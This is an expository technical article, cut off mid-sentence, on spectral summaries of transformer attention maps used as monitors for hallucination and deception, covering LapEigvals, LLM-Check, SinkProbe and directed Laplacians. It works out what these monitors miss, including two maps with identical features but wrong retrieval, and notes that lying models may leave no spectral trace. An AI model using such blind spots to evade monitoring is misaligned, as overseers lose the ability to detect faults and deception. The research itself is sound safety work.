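# What spectral summaries of transformer internals can and cannot reveal to a monitor

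## What a spectral summary is and how a monitor uses one

A spectral summary is a short list of numbers, computed from the eigenvalues or singular values of a matrix, that stands in for the matrix itself. The matrices here come from inside a transformer, the neural-network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced and that nearly all large language models now use. Researchers compute these summaries mainly to build monitors, which are procedures that read the model's internals on an input and raise an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. The most common target is hallucination, which is fluent text that is false or unsupported by the source material. Other targets include prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a document that the model reads) and backdoors (behaviour planted during training that a trigger sets off).

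### Attention as a matrix and as a graph

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each one. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, several attention heads move information between tokens. Each head derives three shorter vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The score between token i and token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each of those two vectors. The softmax function then exponentiates token i's scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive shares that sum to 1.

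Models that write text one token at a time also need a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. "Attention Is All You Need" describes setting every forbidden score to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives the masked tokens zero attention weight.

Take the three tokens "The", "cat" and "slept". Suppose that "cat" has a score of 1.1 with "The" and 0 with itself. The exponentials are about 3 and 1, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose that "slept" has scores of 1.8, 1.1 and 0 with the three tokens in order. The exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, and the shares 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. "The" has no earlier token and gives its whole share to itself. The result is the attention map A of this head on this input:

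| | The | cat | slept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **slept** | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The entry A_ij is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. Each row sums to 1 and every entry above the diagonal is zero, so A is lower triangular. To produce its output for "slept", the head sums the three value vectors with weights 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A contains these weights but not the value vectors themselves.

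Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, read such a map as a weighted directed graph. Each token is a node, and each non-zero entry is an edge whose weight is the attention share. The example has an edge of weight 0.75 from "cat" to "The", edges of 0.60 and 0.30 from "slept" to the two earlier tokens, and a loop at every node. No edge points forward in the text. (Information travels against these edges, from the token that receives attention to the token that gives it.)

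### Eigenvalues, singular values and the Laplacian

An eigenvalue of a square matrix M is a number λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Mv = λv, so M only rescales v. Every attention map has the eigenvalue 1, because the weights in each row sum to 1 and the map therefore leaves a vector of ones unchanged. The map above is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are 1, 0.25 and 0.10.

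The singular values of M measure how much it stretches vectors. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of MᵀM, where Mᵀ is M with rows and columns exchanged, and the largest is the greatest factor by which M can lengthen a vector. They are never negative, and rectangular matrices have them too. In the example they are 1.41, 0.29 and 0.06. The singular values of a symmetric matrix match its eigenvalues up to sign, but an attention map is almost never symmetric, and in the example the two lists differ a good deal. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) proves that the largest singular value of a matrix with rows summing to 1 is at least 1, and equals 1 only if the columns also sum to 1. In the example the column for "The" sums to 2.35, so the largest singular value must exceed 1.

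The Laplacian comes from the theory of undirected graphs, in which an edge between i and j has a single weight w_ij = w_ji. Write W for the matrix of weights and D for the diagonal matrix of degrees, where the degree of a node is the total weight of its edges. The Laplacian is L = D − W. Its usefulness rests on an identity that von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, derives in a few lines. If f assigns a number to every node, then

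fᵀLf = ½ Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

with the sum running over all ordered pairs of nodes. The right-hand side measures how much f varies across the edges. It is never negative, so the eigenvalues of L are not negative either. It is zero only when f takes the same value at both ends of every edge, which means that f is constant on each connected component (a piece of the graph with no edges to the rest). One can choose a separate constant for each component, and so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of components.

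An example graph has four nodes, a, b, c and d. Edges of weight 1 join a to b and c to d, and an edge of adjustable weight joins b to c.

| Weight of the link b–c | Laplacian eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.095, 2, 2.105 |
| 1 | 0, 0.586, 2, 3.414 |

Without the link, the graph has two components and two zero eigenvalues. A weak link leaves one eigenvalue at zero and raises the second barely above it. This second eigenvalue, called the Fiedler value, rises as the link strengthens and measures how hard the graph is to cut in two.

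Applying this to attention requires a symmetric map, so the usual first step is symmetrisation, which replaces A by (A + Aᵀ)/2. The three-token map then has edges of weight 0.375, 0.30 and 0.15, and a Fiedler value of 0.63. A token's attention to itself does not affect this value, because loops cancel out of D − W. Some authors instead build a Laplacian from the directed map. von Luxburg warns that the literature has no single convention for which matrix is called the Laplacian. The same is true of work on transformers, so two papers may use "Laplacian eigenvalues" for quite different quantities.

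### Three sources of spectra

Spectral summaries can be computed from hidden states as well as attention maps. Stacking the vectors of all n tokens at one layer gives a matrix with n rows, usually far from square. *EigenTrack*, a detector by Ettori (2025), slides a window over these vectors as the model writes, computes the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, and feeds statistics of those eigenvalues to a small recurrent classifier. *D-Score* (2026) reduces the hidden-state matrix to a count of the singular values that are large relative to the largest one, and flags the text as hallucinated when the count exceeds a cutoff. Some methods combine the two sources by treating the hidden states as signals on the attention graph.

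Both kinds of matrix change with every input. Weight matrices, the third source, stay fixed after training, so their spectra can describe a model or one of its layers but cannot distinguish a good answer from a bad one by the same model. For example, *SETOL* (2025) offers a theory for measures of layer quality based on heavy-tailed spectra, in which the largest eigenvalues follow a power law.

### From matrix to alarm

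LapEigvals, the detector of Binkowski and colleagues, contains every step of a typical monitor. They ran three open models on question-answering datasets and recorded the attention map of each head in each layer. From each map they formed a directed Laplacian, sorted its eigenvalues and kept the k largest, with k between 5 and 100. They joined the lists from all heads into one long vector and shrank it to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method for replacing many correlated quantities with fewer combinations of them. Finally, they trained a logistic regression on these numbers as a probe, i.e. a small classifier trained on internal features. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, provided the training labels by judging whether each answer was correct.

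A monitor can also work without a trained probe. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) takes the Fiedler value of the last layer's symmetrised attention graph and expresses it in standard deviations from the mean for factual statements. The detector flags a hallucination when the result exceeds a threshold, which Noël tuned separately for each subject domain. It classified 71 of 80 test samples correctly (88.75%). Since 50 of the samples were factual and 30 hallucinated, calling everything factual would have classified 50 correctly. The sample is small, so the result illustrates the method better than it measures its accuracy. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) extends the approach to mistakes in a model's use of external tools, using the Fiedler value and three other diagnostics from each layer.

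The operator decides what happens after an alarm. Google runs probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes use hidden states directly, without any spectra, but the final stage is the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a threshold above which the system can trigger a mitigation instead of continuing to generate. It also tests a version with two thresholds, which sends only the uncertain cases, with scores between the two, to a language model that takes more compute to run. Such probes need little extra computation because the model computes its hidden states anyway. A monitor that uses attention maps saves less computation, because fast implementations of attention never store the full map and the monitor has to compute it again.

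The main reason to compress attention maps is their size. Row i of a causal map has i entries that must sum to 1, so i − 1 of them are free. A map for n tokens therefore has n(n − 1)/2 free numbers, or 499,500 for a text of 1,000 tokens. Each head in each layer produces one map. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the LapEigvals experiments, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 maps with about 511 million free numbers in total. A classifier with that many inputs would easily overfit a few thousand labelled answers. The number of inputs would also change with the length of the text, but a logistic regression needs a fixed number. A vector of 512 numbers solves both problems, at a compression of roughly a million to one.

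Some of the loss is deliberate. SinkProbe, a later detector by Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), uses the same pipeline but replaces the eigenvalues with sink scores. A token's sink score is the average attention it receives from the tokens that can attend to it; in the example above, the scores are about 0.78, 0.28 and 0.10. SinkProbe keeps the largest few scores per head and discards the identity and position of their tokens. The probe's input therefore shows that attention was concentrated, but not whether it was on the user's question or on a comma.

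If the discarded numbers were mostly irrelevant detail, the monitor has lost little. But if the difference between a sound computation and a faulty one lay in those numbers, no probe trained on the summary can recover it, however much training data it has. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) examines what can and cannot be inferred from spectral diagnostics of attention, and does not try to build a stronger detector.

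### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are hallucinated. The monitor flags 40 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 sound answers. Its recall, the share of hallucinations it catches, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of sound answers it flags, is 10%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are justified, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Precision depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. If half of the answers were hallucinated, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 89%.

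All three figures belong to one particular threshold. Most papers report instead the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a random positive case and S⁻ that of a random negative one. If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two sound ones 0.5 and 0.2, the hallucinated answer ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. LapEigvals reached 0.889 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

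A ranking score of this kind does not determine how the monitor behaves at a threshold whose false-alarm rate an operator can tolerate. It also does not measure how false alarms accumulate over repeated checks. Gao considers an agent, a model that acts in many steps, whose monitor checks each step with a 5% false-alarm rate. Over ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%.

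### Faults and deception

The training labels determine what a score is evidence of. LapEigvals was trained on answers marked correct or incorrect, so its positive cases are faults in which the computation went wrong somewhere and produced a false answer. These cases differ from deception, in which the computation works and the output misleads.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy by comparing a model's belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing its statement with its belief. "Belief" here means the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. A model lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief in order to have someone accept that statement. A model can therefore be accurate but dishonest, for instance if it gives the right figure in answer to a neutral question and a wrong one when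 the prompt asks for a flattering press release. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

Researchers disagree over how much intent the definition should include. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest errors, hallucinations, and known falsehoods told without deceptive intent. They argue that researchers can seldom label examples of strategic deception confidently, because doing so requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals. For this reason, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) set intent aside in *Telling FIBS* and look for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. The text alone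 may not show whether a statement is a knowing falsehood. In one of their experiments, two models each deny having a particular hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure, but only one denial is true.

Binkowski and colleagues chose the Laplacian because they hypothesized that hallucinations accompany a disturbance in the flow of information, perhaps a bottleneck, and the eigenvalues of a graph are a reasonable place to look for one. We have no comparable reason to expect a disturbance when a model lies. To mislead well, a model arguably has to retrieve the true answer, keep track of the context and compose a plausible alternative, all of which require attention to work properly.

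## The eigenvalues of a causally masked attention map

The eigenvalues of a causally masked attention map are the shares of attention that the tokens give to themselves. The mask makes the map lower triangular, and the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries. Because these eigenvalues do not depend on the attention between different tokens, they cannot reveal a bottleneck in the attention graph.

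### Why only the diagonal matters

A number λ is an eigenvalue of A exactly when the determinant of A − λI is zero, where I is the identity matrix. A determinant is a signed sum of products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column. Row 1 of a lower triangular matrix has non-zero entries only in column 1, so every non-zero product must use that column for row 1. Row 2 can have non-zero entries in columns 1 and 2, but row 1 has already used column 1, which leaves column 2. Continuing down to the last row leaves a single product, the one along the diagonal:

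det(A − λI) = (A₁₁ − λ)(A₂₂ − λ) ⋯ (Aₙₙ − λ)

This is zero exactly when λ equals a diagonal entry. The entries below the diagonal do not appear in it, so if "slept" in the three-token example gave 0.90 of its attention to "cat" and nothing to "The", the eigenvalues would still be 1, 0.25 and 0.10.

Treating the attention map as a weighted graph gives the same result. For any weighted graph, the sum of the k-th powers of the eigenvalues equals the total weight of the closed walks with k steps, which end at the node where they began. No edge of a causal map points forward in the text, so a walk that leaves a token cannot return to it. The only closed walks are therefore those that repeat a single token's self-loop.

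Because each row sums to 1, the diagonal also determines the total attention that token i gives to earlier tokens, 1 − A_ii, but not how that attention is divided among them. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the diagonal holds 999 of the map's 499,500 free numbers, or one in 500 (the first token's weight is always 1, so it isn't free).

The eigenvalues still omit the off-diagonal weights when several layers are combined. One can follow information through two layers by multiplying their maps. The entry in row i and column j of the product is the total weight of all two-step paths from token i to token j. The product of two lower triangular matrices is also lower triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, each of which is the product of the corresponding diagonal entries in the two maps. If both layers have the three-token map, "slept" has a weight of 0.885 with "The", 0.105 with "cat"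 and 0.01 with itself in the product. The eigenvalues are 1, 0.0625 and 0.01, which include only the smallest of those three weights. Reversing the order of two different maps would also leave the eigenvalues of their product unchanged.

In a deep stack these eigenvalues soon become negligible. A token that gives itself an attention weight of 0.3 in each of 32 layers contributes an eigenvalue of 0.3³², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Some analyses average each map with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. A self-attention weight a then becomes (1 + a)/2, so the eigenvalues shrink more slowly. A weight of 0.3 becomes 0.65, which still gives an eigenvalue of only about 10⁻⁶ over 32 layers. The matrix stays triangular under this averaging, and also when the heads of a layer are averaged.

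### LLM-Check's attention score

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, built a hallucination detector on this property. The determinant of a matrix is the product of its eigenvalues, so for a causal map its logarithm is a sum over the diagonal. Their attention score divides this sum by the number of tokens m,

(1/m) log det A = (1/m) Σ log A_jj

and combines the results from all heads in a layer. The three-token map has a score of (log 1 + log 0.25 + log 0.10)/3, or −1.23. Dividing by m removes the most direct effect of length, though later tokens still have more tokens among which to share their attention. The logarithm gives great weight to very small entries: a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the score as much as a fall from 1 to 0.1.

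The method needs no training or repeated sampling. A model processes the finished text once, and the method takes the logarithms of the diagonal entries of the model's attention maps. The method can therefore also check text that a different model wrote. Scoring all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B took 0.22 seconds per passage, while INSIDE, which compares several sampled answers, took about 98 seconds.

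To illustrate the score, Sriramanan and colleagues compare two versions of a paragraph about a television programme. One gives the correct title, "The Ballad of Big Al", and the other calls it "The Song of Big Al". The mean log self-attention over the title is −5.85 in the correct version and −5.42 in the false one, which correspond to typical self-attention weights of about 0.29% and 0.44%. In both versions, more than 99.5% of a typical token's attention goes to other tokens. If the false title reduced the model's attention to context, the reduction was far too small to matter by itself, and the score is better understood as a weak correlate of something else.

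On passages in which human annotators had marked hallucinations, the attention score reached an AUROC of 0.723 with Llama-2-7B, using layer 21, compared with 0.590 for INSIDE. But at a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate, the attention score detected only 15% of the hallucinated passages. Its AUROC was lower on summaries of news articles, at 0.542 for summaries by Llama-2-7B itself and an average of 0.583 for those by four other models. Performance also varied widely from one layer to the next.

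Researchers disagree about whether a higher or lower score indicates a hallucination. LLM-Check reports higher self-attention in hallucinated text. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same score but treats weakened self-attention as the possible warning sign. In their 2026 work on SinkProbe, Binkowski and colleagues cite LLM-Check as finding lower values in hallucinated text, although it reports higher ones.

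The direction probably depends on the kind of fault. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, wrote template answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, and then damaged them in one way at a time. They had Llama-3.1-8B read the answers and recorded its attention maps. With the three subjects mixed together, the attention score gave these results at the most severe level of damage:

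| Damage to the answer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answers a different question | 0.96 |
| Stops too early | 0.83 |
| Adds a word such as "maybe" | 0.66 |
| Gives a wrong number | 0.60 |
| Repeats itself with conflicting numbers | 0.08 |

An AUROC of 0.08 is far from chance, since it means the score was almost always lower for the self-contradicting answers than for the others. One likely reason is that repetition gives each token earlier copies to attend to, so it attends less to itself. An operator could reverse the sign to catch these answers, but would then miss the irrelevant ones. These figures are also optimistic, because Yeats and colleagues report the best layer for each.

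The weak result for wrong numbers comes partly from mixing subjects. Within a single subject, the AUROC was 0.86 for multiplication, 0.75 for dates and 0.65 for counting. The score's typical value differs more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so no single threshold works for all three. Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with six copies in which they changed the number by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction. For the smallest errors, this raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.89. To use this correction, a monitor must locate the exact answer in the text and construct plausible alternatives, which is easy for a number but harder for an explanation.

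### LapEigvals

A trained probe can learn a separate direction for each head, which turns out to matter more than the choice of spectral feature. Binkowski and colleagues tested this in their 2025 work on LapEigvals, using answers by Llama-3.1-8B to the trivia questions of TriviaQA. The untrained attention score, averaged over all heads, had an AUROC of 0.532, close to chance. A logistic regression that received the log-determinant of every head as a separate input reached 0.842. When they replaced the log-determinants with the largest eigenvalues of each map, the result was 0.843. As many as 100 self-attention weights per head thus served no better than one average of their logarithms. (The largest of these eigenvalues is always 1, so it is useless as a feature.)

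LapEigvals reached 0.889 on the same answers by changing the matrix. Its Laplacian is L = D − A, where D is diagonal with entries

d_i = (sum of column i of A) / (number of non-zero entries in column i)

The row sums would all be 1 because of the softmax, so they could not be used to distinguish tokens. The column sums differ because they measure how much attention each token receives. Binkowski and colleagues divide each column sum by the number of tokens that can attend to token i, because earlier tokens would otherwise have larger sums from having more tokens after them. Subtracting A from a diagonal matrix leaves a triangular matrix, so the eigenvalues of L are again its diagonal entries, d_i − A_ii. The remaining steps (sorting, keeping the k largest per head, compression to 512 numbers and logistic regression) are the same as for the raw eigenvalues.

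LapEigvals outscored the raw eigenvalues on five of six datasets with this model. With five eigenvalues per head, it did better on TriviaQA than the raw eigenvalues did with 100. Four prompts for generating the answers gave AUROCs between 0.882 and 0.895. These results come from single training runs, without error bars.

The probe transfers unevenly to other datasets. The table gives AUROCs for probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of figures is for LapEigvals probes trained and tested on answers from the same dataset, and the other two are for probes trained only on answers from TriviaQA.

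| Test dataset | LapEigvals, same dataset | LapEigvals, from TriviaQA | Raw eigenvalues, from TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.843 |
| NQ-Open | 0.827 | 0.818 | 0.786 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.742 |
| HaluEvalQA | 0.873 | 0.813 | 0.770 |
| CoQA | 0.830 | 0.702 | 0.577 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.829 | 0.522 | 0.616 |

The loss is small on NQ-Open, which also consists of short factual questions, and larger on CoQA, where the questions form a conversation about a passage. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the transferred probe is barely better than chance. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's small size or imbalance may explain this. It has 817 questions, of which at most a fifth served as test cases. But transfer also fails in the opposite direction. A probe trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.529 and 0.631 on the other five datasets,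 so its 0.829 on TruthfulQA itself probably reflects something peculiar to those questions. Another possible explanation is that recalling a familiar misconception from the training data looks much like recalling a fact.

The features also depend on training labels to perform well. *MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) used them in a detector without training labels, which compares an answer with 50 others sampled at ten levels of randomness. The AUROC ranged from 0.469 to 0.742 across three models and several settings. The benchmark differed from the one used for LapEigvals, so the comparison is loose, but the eigenvalues alone clearly do not separate true from false answers consistently.

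These eigenvalues cannot test the bottleneck hypothesis behind LapEigvals in the usual way. The results that connect an ordinary Laplacian's eigenvalues to components and weak links rest on symmetric weights and on rows that sum to zero, and the matrix D − A in LapEigvals has neither. Its eigenvalues can be negative. In the three-token example they are about −0.22, 0.03 and 0. The last token's eigenvalue is zero in every map, because the only token that can attend to it is itself. (Symmetrising the map, or building a Laplacian designed for directed graphs, avoids the problem.)

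### Attention sinks

Binkowski and colleagues returned to these eigenvalues in 2026 and found a simpler description. The entry d_i is the same quantity as token i's sink score, s_i. Each eigenvalue is therefore

λ_i = s_i − A_ii

or sink score minus self-attention. This follows in one line from the 2025 definition, yet it changes the interpretation considerably. LapEigvals does better than the raw eigenvalues because its degree matrix brings in the column averages, which depend on attention between different tokens. The Laplacian's spectrum adds no information about how the graph is connected.

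The term sink score comes from research on attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention despite having little meaning. The most common sink is the special marker at the start of the text, but spaces, punctuation and formatting marks can also be sinks. One explanation is that the softmax forces every row of the attention map to sum to 1, even when no token is useful to the head. If most of the attention goes to a sink with a small value vector, the head's output is close to zero and leaves the hidden states nearly unchanged. Binkowski and colleagues cite earlier work that describes sinks as a protection against over-mixing, in which the hidden states of different tokens become too similar.

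Subtracting self-attention obscures the strongest sink. The first token has a self-attention of 1, so its eigenvalue is s₁ − 1, which is never positive. A first token that receives 90% of all attention has an eigenvalue of −0.1 and may not be among the k largest values that LapEigvals keeps. SinkProbe doesn't subtract self-attention and uses the largest sink scores directly.

Binkowski and colleagues compared SinkProbe with six other attention-based detectors on four open models and seven datasets, including factual questions and mathematical word problems. GPT-4.1 labelled most of the answers, and a program checked the answers for one of the mathematics datasets. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat LapEigvals in 26. With Mistral-Nemo on TriviaQA, for example, the AUROC was 0.878 for SinkProbe, 0.860 for LapEigvals and 0.815 for the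 raw eigenvalues.

SinkProbe's advantage is consistent but usually small. Binkowski and colleagues split each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn, which gives a standard deviation for every AUROC. In at least 15 of the 23 wins, SinkProbe's lead over the next-best method was smaller than its own standard deviation. With Llama-3.2-3B on HaluEvalQA, the lead was 0.847 to 0.846. All the methods used the same five splits, so some of this variation affects them equally, and a small lead that recurs across many datasets is still some evidence that SinkProbe is better. Its largest win and largest loss both came on UMWP, a set of mathematical problems. It won by 0.879 to 0.838 with Llama-3.1-8B, but lost to the probe on log-determinants by 0.757 to 0.809 with Llama-3.2-3B. The reported figures also use whichever number of scores per head worked best on each dataset, which makes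 all of the methods that keep the top k values look a little better than they would in practice.

Binkowski and colleagues tested which sink scores mattered by training the probe with a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero. Between 1% and 4% of the features kept nonzero coefficients. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 38 of 6,720 did. Such a penalty tends to keep one feature from a group of similar ones, so the discarded features may contain much of the same information. A second measure did spread importance over more features, although the top-ranked ones largely overlapped. The important features were mostly in the middle and final layers. Some had positive coefficients and others negative, so hallucination is not simply associated with stronger sinks.

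The highest-ranking sink was almost always in the prompt and was usually the start marker. Lower-ranking sinks appeared more often in the model's answer, especially on GSM8K. Accuracy rose noticeably when the number of scores per head increased from two to five, which suggests that the lower-ranking sinks matter for detection.

A sink's effect on the model also depends on its value vector, which is not part of the attention map. A sink can dominate the outputs of many tokens if its value vector is large, but it changes little if the vector is small, however much attention it draws. For each layer, Binkowski and colleagues measured the size of the attention outputs at the tokens the probe relied on and averaged the difference between hallucinated and sound answers. For Llama-3.2-3B on two datasets, this difference peaked in the middle layers, where the probe's coefficients were also largest.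 They conclude that the probe mainly detects sinks with unusually large value vectors, though the difference and the coefficients diverged in some layers.

Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence is correlational. The probe shows that sink scores differ between correct and incorrect answers, and the layer comparison shows that two quantities tend to peak in the same place, but neither shows that sinks cause hallucinations. A hard or unfamiliar question could make the model answer wrongly and attend more to formatting marks, and differences in answer length could also shift the sink scores. A causal test would have to intervene on the model, for example by disabling the heads that form the relevant sinks and checking whether it then hallucinates less. Binkowski and colleagues propose this experiment but have not carried it out.

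### Two maps with identical features

A small example shows what all these features miss. Suppose that token 1 gives Anna's age and token 2 gives Ben's. At token 3 the model needs to retrieve Anna's age, and at token 4 it needs Ben's. The first map does this correctly:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
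| **4** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The second map swaps the first two entries of row 3 with those of row 4, so token 3 attends mainly to Ben's age and token 4 to Anna's:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **4** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The swap leaves the diagonal unchanged and moves entries only within their columns, so the column sums stay at 2.2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2. Every feature in this section then agrees:

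| Feature | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Attention score | −0.877 | −0.877 |
| Sink scores | 0.55, 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 |
| LapEigvals | −0.45, −0.10, −0.10, 0 | −0.45, −0.10, −0.10, 0 |

The diagonal and column sums determine the whole map for up to three tokens, but not for four or more. With n tokens, they leave (n − 2)(n − 3)/2 numbers free to vary, which is 1 for four tokens and 497,503 for a thousand. A map of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 free numbers in total, so a monitor that kept every diagonal entry and every column sum, in order, would fix only 1,997 of them. LapEigvals and SinkProbe keep at most 100 values per head and discard their order in the text.

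The loss is exact for a single map, but a monitor of the whole model might still detect the mistake. If a head retrieves the wrong age, the hidden states of tokens 3 and 4 change. Later layers compute their queries and keys from those states, so their self-attention weights and sink scores may also change. A probe on all layers could detect such changes if they differ from those that follow correct retrieval, but the mathematics does not guarantee that they do.

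The singular values depend on the entries below the diagonal, and they do differ:

| | Largest | Second | Third | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First map** | 1.330 | 0.724 | 0.270 | 0.115 |
| **Second map** | 1.328 | 0.740 | 0.223 | 0.137 |

The two lists of singular values differ only modestly, partly because both satisfy the same two constraints. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared matrix entries, which is 2.38 for both maps. The product of the singular values equals the absolute value of the determinant, which is 0.03 for both. The largest singular value, the one most often used as a summary, differs by only 0.002. The lists can be told apart, but neither indicates which map retrieved the right ages.

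## Laplacians built for directed graphs

An attention map is a directed graph, and graph theorists have designed several Laplacians for such graphs. Many of them have real eigenvalues, which the ordinary Laplacian of a directed graph may not. The best-known one assumes that every node can be reached from every other. A causal mask breaks this assumption because no path leads from a token to a later one.

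### Chung's Laplacian

*Laplacians and the Cheeger Inequality for Directed Graphs* (Chung, 2005) starts from a random walk that moves from node u to node v with probability P(u, v). An attention map can serve as P without changes, because its entries are non-negative and its rows sum to 1. In the three-token example, a walker on "slept" moves to "The" with probability 0.60, moves to "cat" with probability 0.30 and stays put with probability 0.10.

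Suppose that the graph is strongly connected, meaning that directed paths lead from every node to every other. Then exactly one probability distribution φ satisfies φP = φ. This stationary distribution gives the share of time that the walker spends at each node in the long run. With Φ as the diagonal matrix of these shares, Chung's Laplacian is

ℒ = I − (Φ^½ P Φ^−½ + Φ^−½ Pᵀ Φ^½) / 2

The product φ(u)P(u, v) is the probability that flows along the edge from u to v at each step. The flow into any set of nodes equals the flow out of it. Chung's formula also makes the matrix symmetric, by averaging each edge's flow with the flow in the reverse direction. But it weights the edges by φ first, so the averaging leaves the flow across every cut unchanged.

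This property gives directed graphs a Cheeger inequality, a theorem that ties an eigenvalue to a bottleneck. Take every way of dividing the nodes into two sets, and divide the flow from one set to the other by the total φ of the smaller set. The lowest ratio is the conductance h. Chung proves that the second-smallest eigenvalue λ₁ of ℒ satisfies

h²/2 ≤ λ₁ ≤ 2h

so a value of λ₁ near zero guarantees a bottleneck, and a large one rules it out.

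Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so it is an absorbing state: a random walk that reaches it never leaves. Every other token gives the first one some weight, because softmax never produces an exact zero for an allowed token, so the walk eventually ends up there. Starting from "slept", the probability of being at "The" is 0.60 after one step, 0.885 after two and 0.970 after three.

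The stationary distribution is thus 1 for the first token and 0 for the rest, whatever the text. Chung's formula then fails, because Φ^−½ requires division by zero. Chung also gives an unnormalised version, Φ − (ΦP + PᵀΦ)/2, which avoids this division, but for a causal map it is the zero matrix. A common workaround for graphs that are not strongly connected is to apply Chung's Laplacian to the largest strongly connected component, as *An application of neighbourhoods in digraphs to the classification of binary dynamics* (2021) does. This does not help here, because every such component in a causal map is a single token.

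A similar collapse occurs over many layers whose attention maps differ. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in stacks of attention layers without residual connections, each token's context converges exponentially to the first token as depth increases, regardless of the tokens' meaning. A sliding window, which limits how far back a token can attend, slows this convergence but doesn't prevent it. If the first K tokens can all attend to one another, the context converges to those K tokens instead.

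*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives an exact formula for the case in which every token spreads its attention evenly over all allowed tokens. After H layers, the influence of a position that is a fraction x of the way through a long text has density

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

Integrating this gives the first tenth of the text 10% of the influence on the last token after one layer, 33% after two and 80% after four. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves that stronger residual connections counteract this drift by shifting influence towards recent tokens. The first token remains just as absorbing, because averaging a map with the identity matrix does not change the map's stationary distribution.

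Other constructions do not require strong connectivity. *Nonlinear Laplacian for Digraphs and Its Applications to Network Analysis* (Yoshida, 2016) defines an operator that needs no stationary distribution and proves a Cheeger-like inequality for it. *Cheeger Inequalities for Directed Graphs and Hypergraphs Using Reweighted Eigenvalues* (Lau, Tung and Wang, 2022) relates reweighted eigenvalues to vertex expansion, which measures how many nodes border a set. But a causal mask limits what any one-way measure of bottlenecks can reveal, because no edge leads from the first k tokens to the later ones. A conductance that counts only the edges leaving a set is therefore zero for every causal map.

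### Random restarts

Google's PageRank algorithm faced the same difficulty with web pages that have no outgoing links. Its solution was to let the walker occasionally jump to a random page. For an attention map, the new transition matrix is

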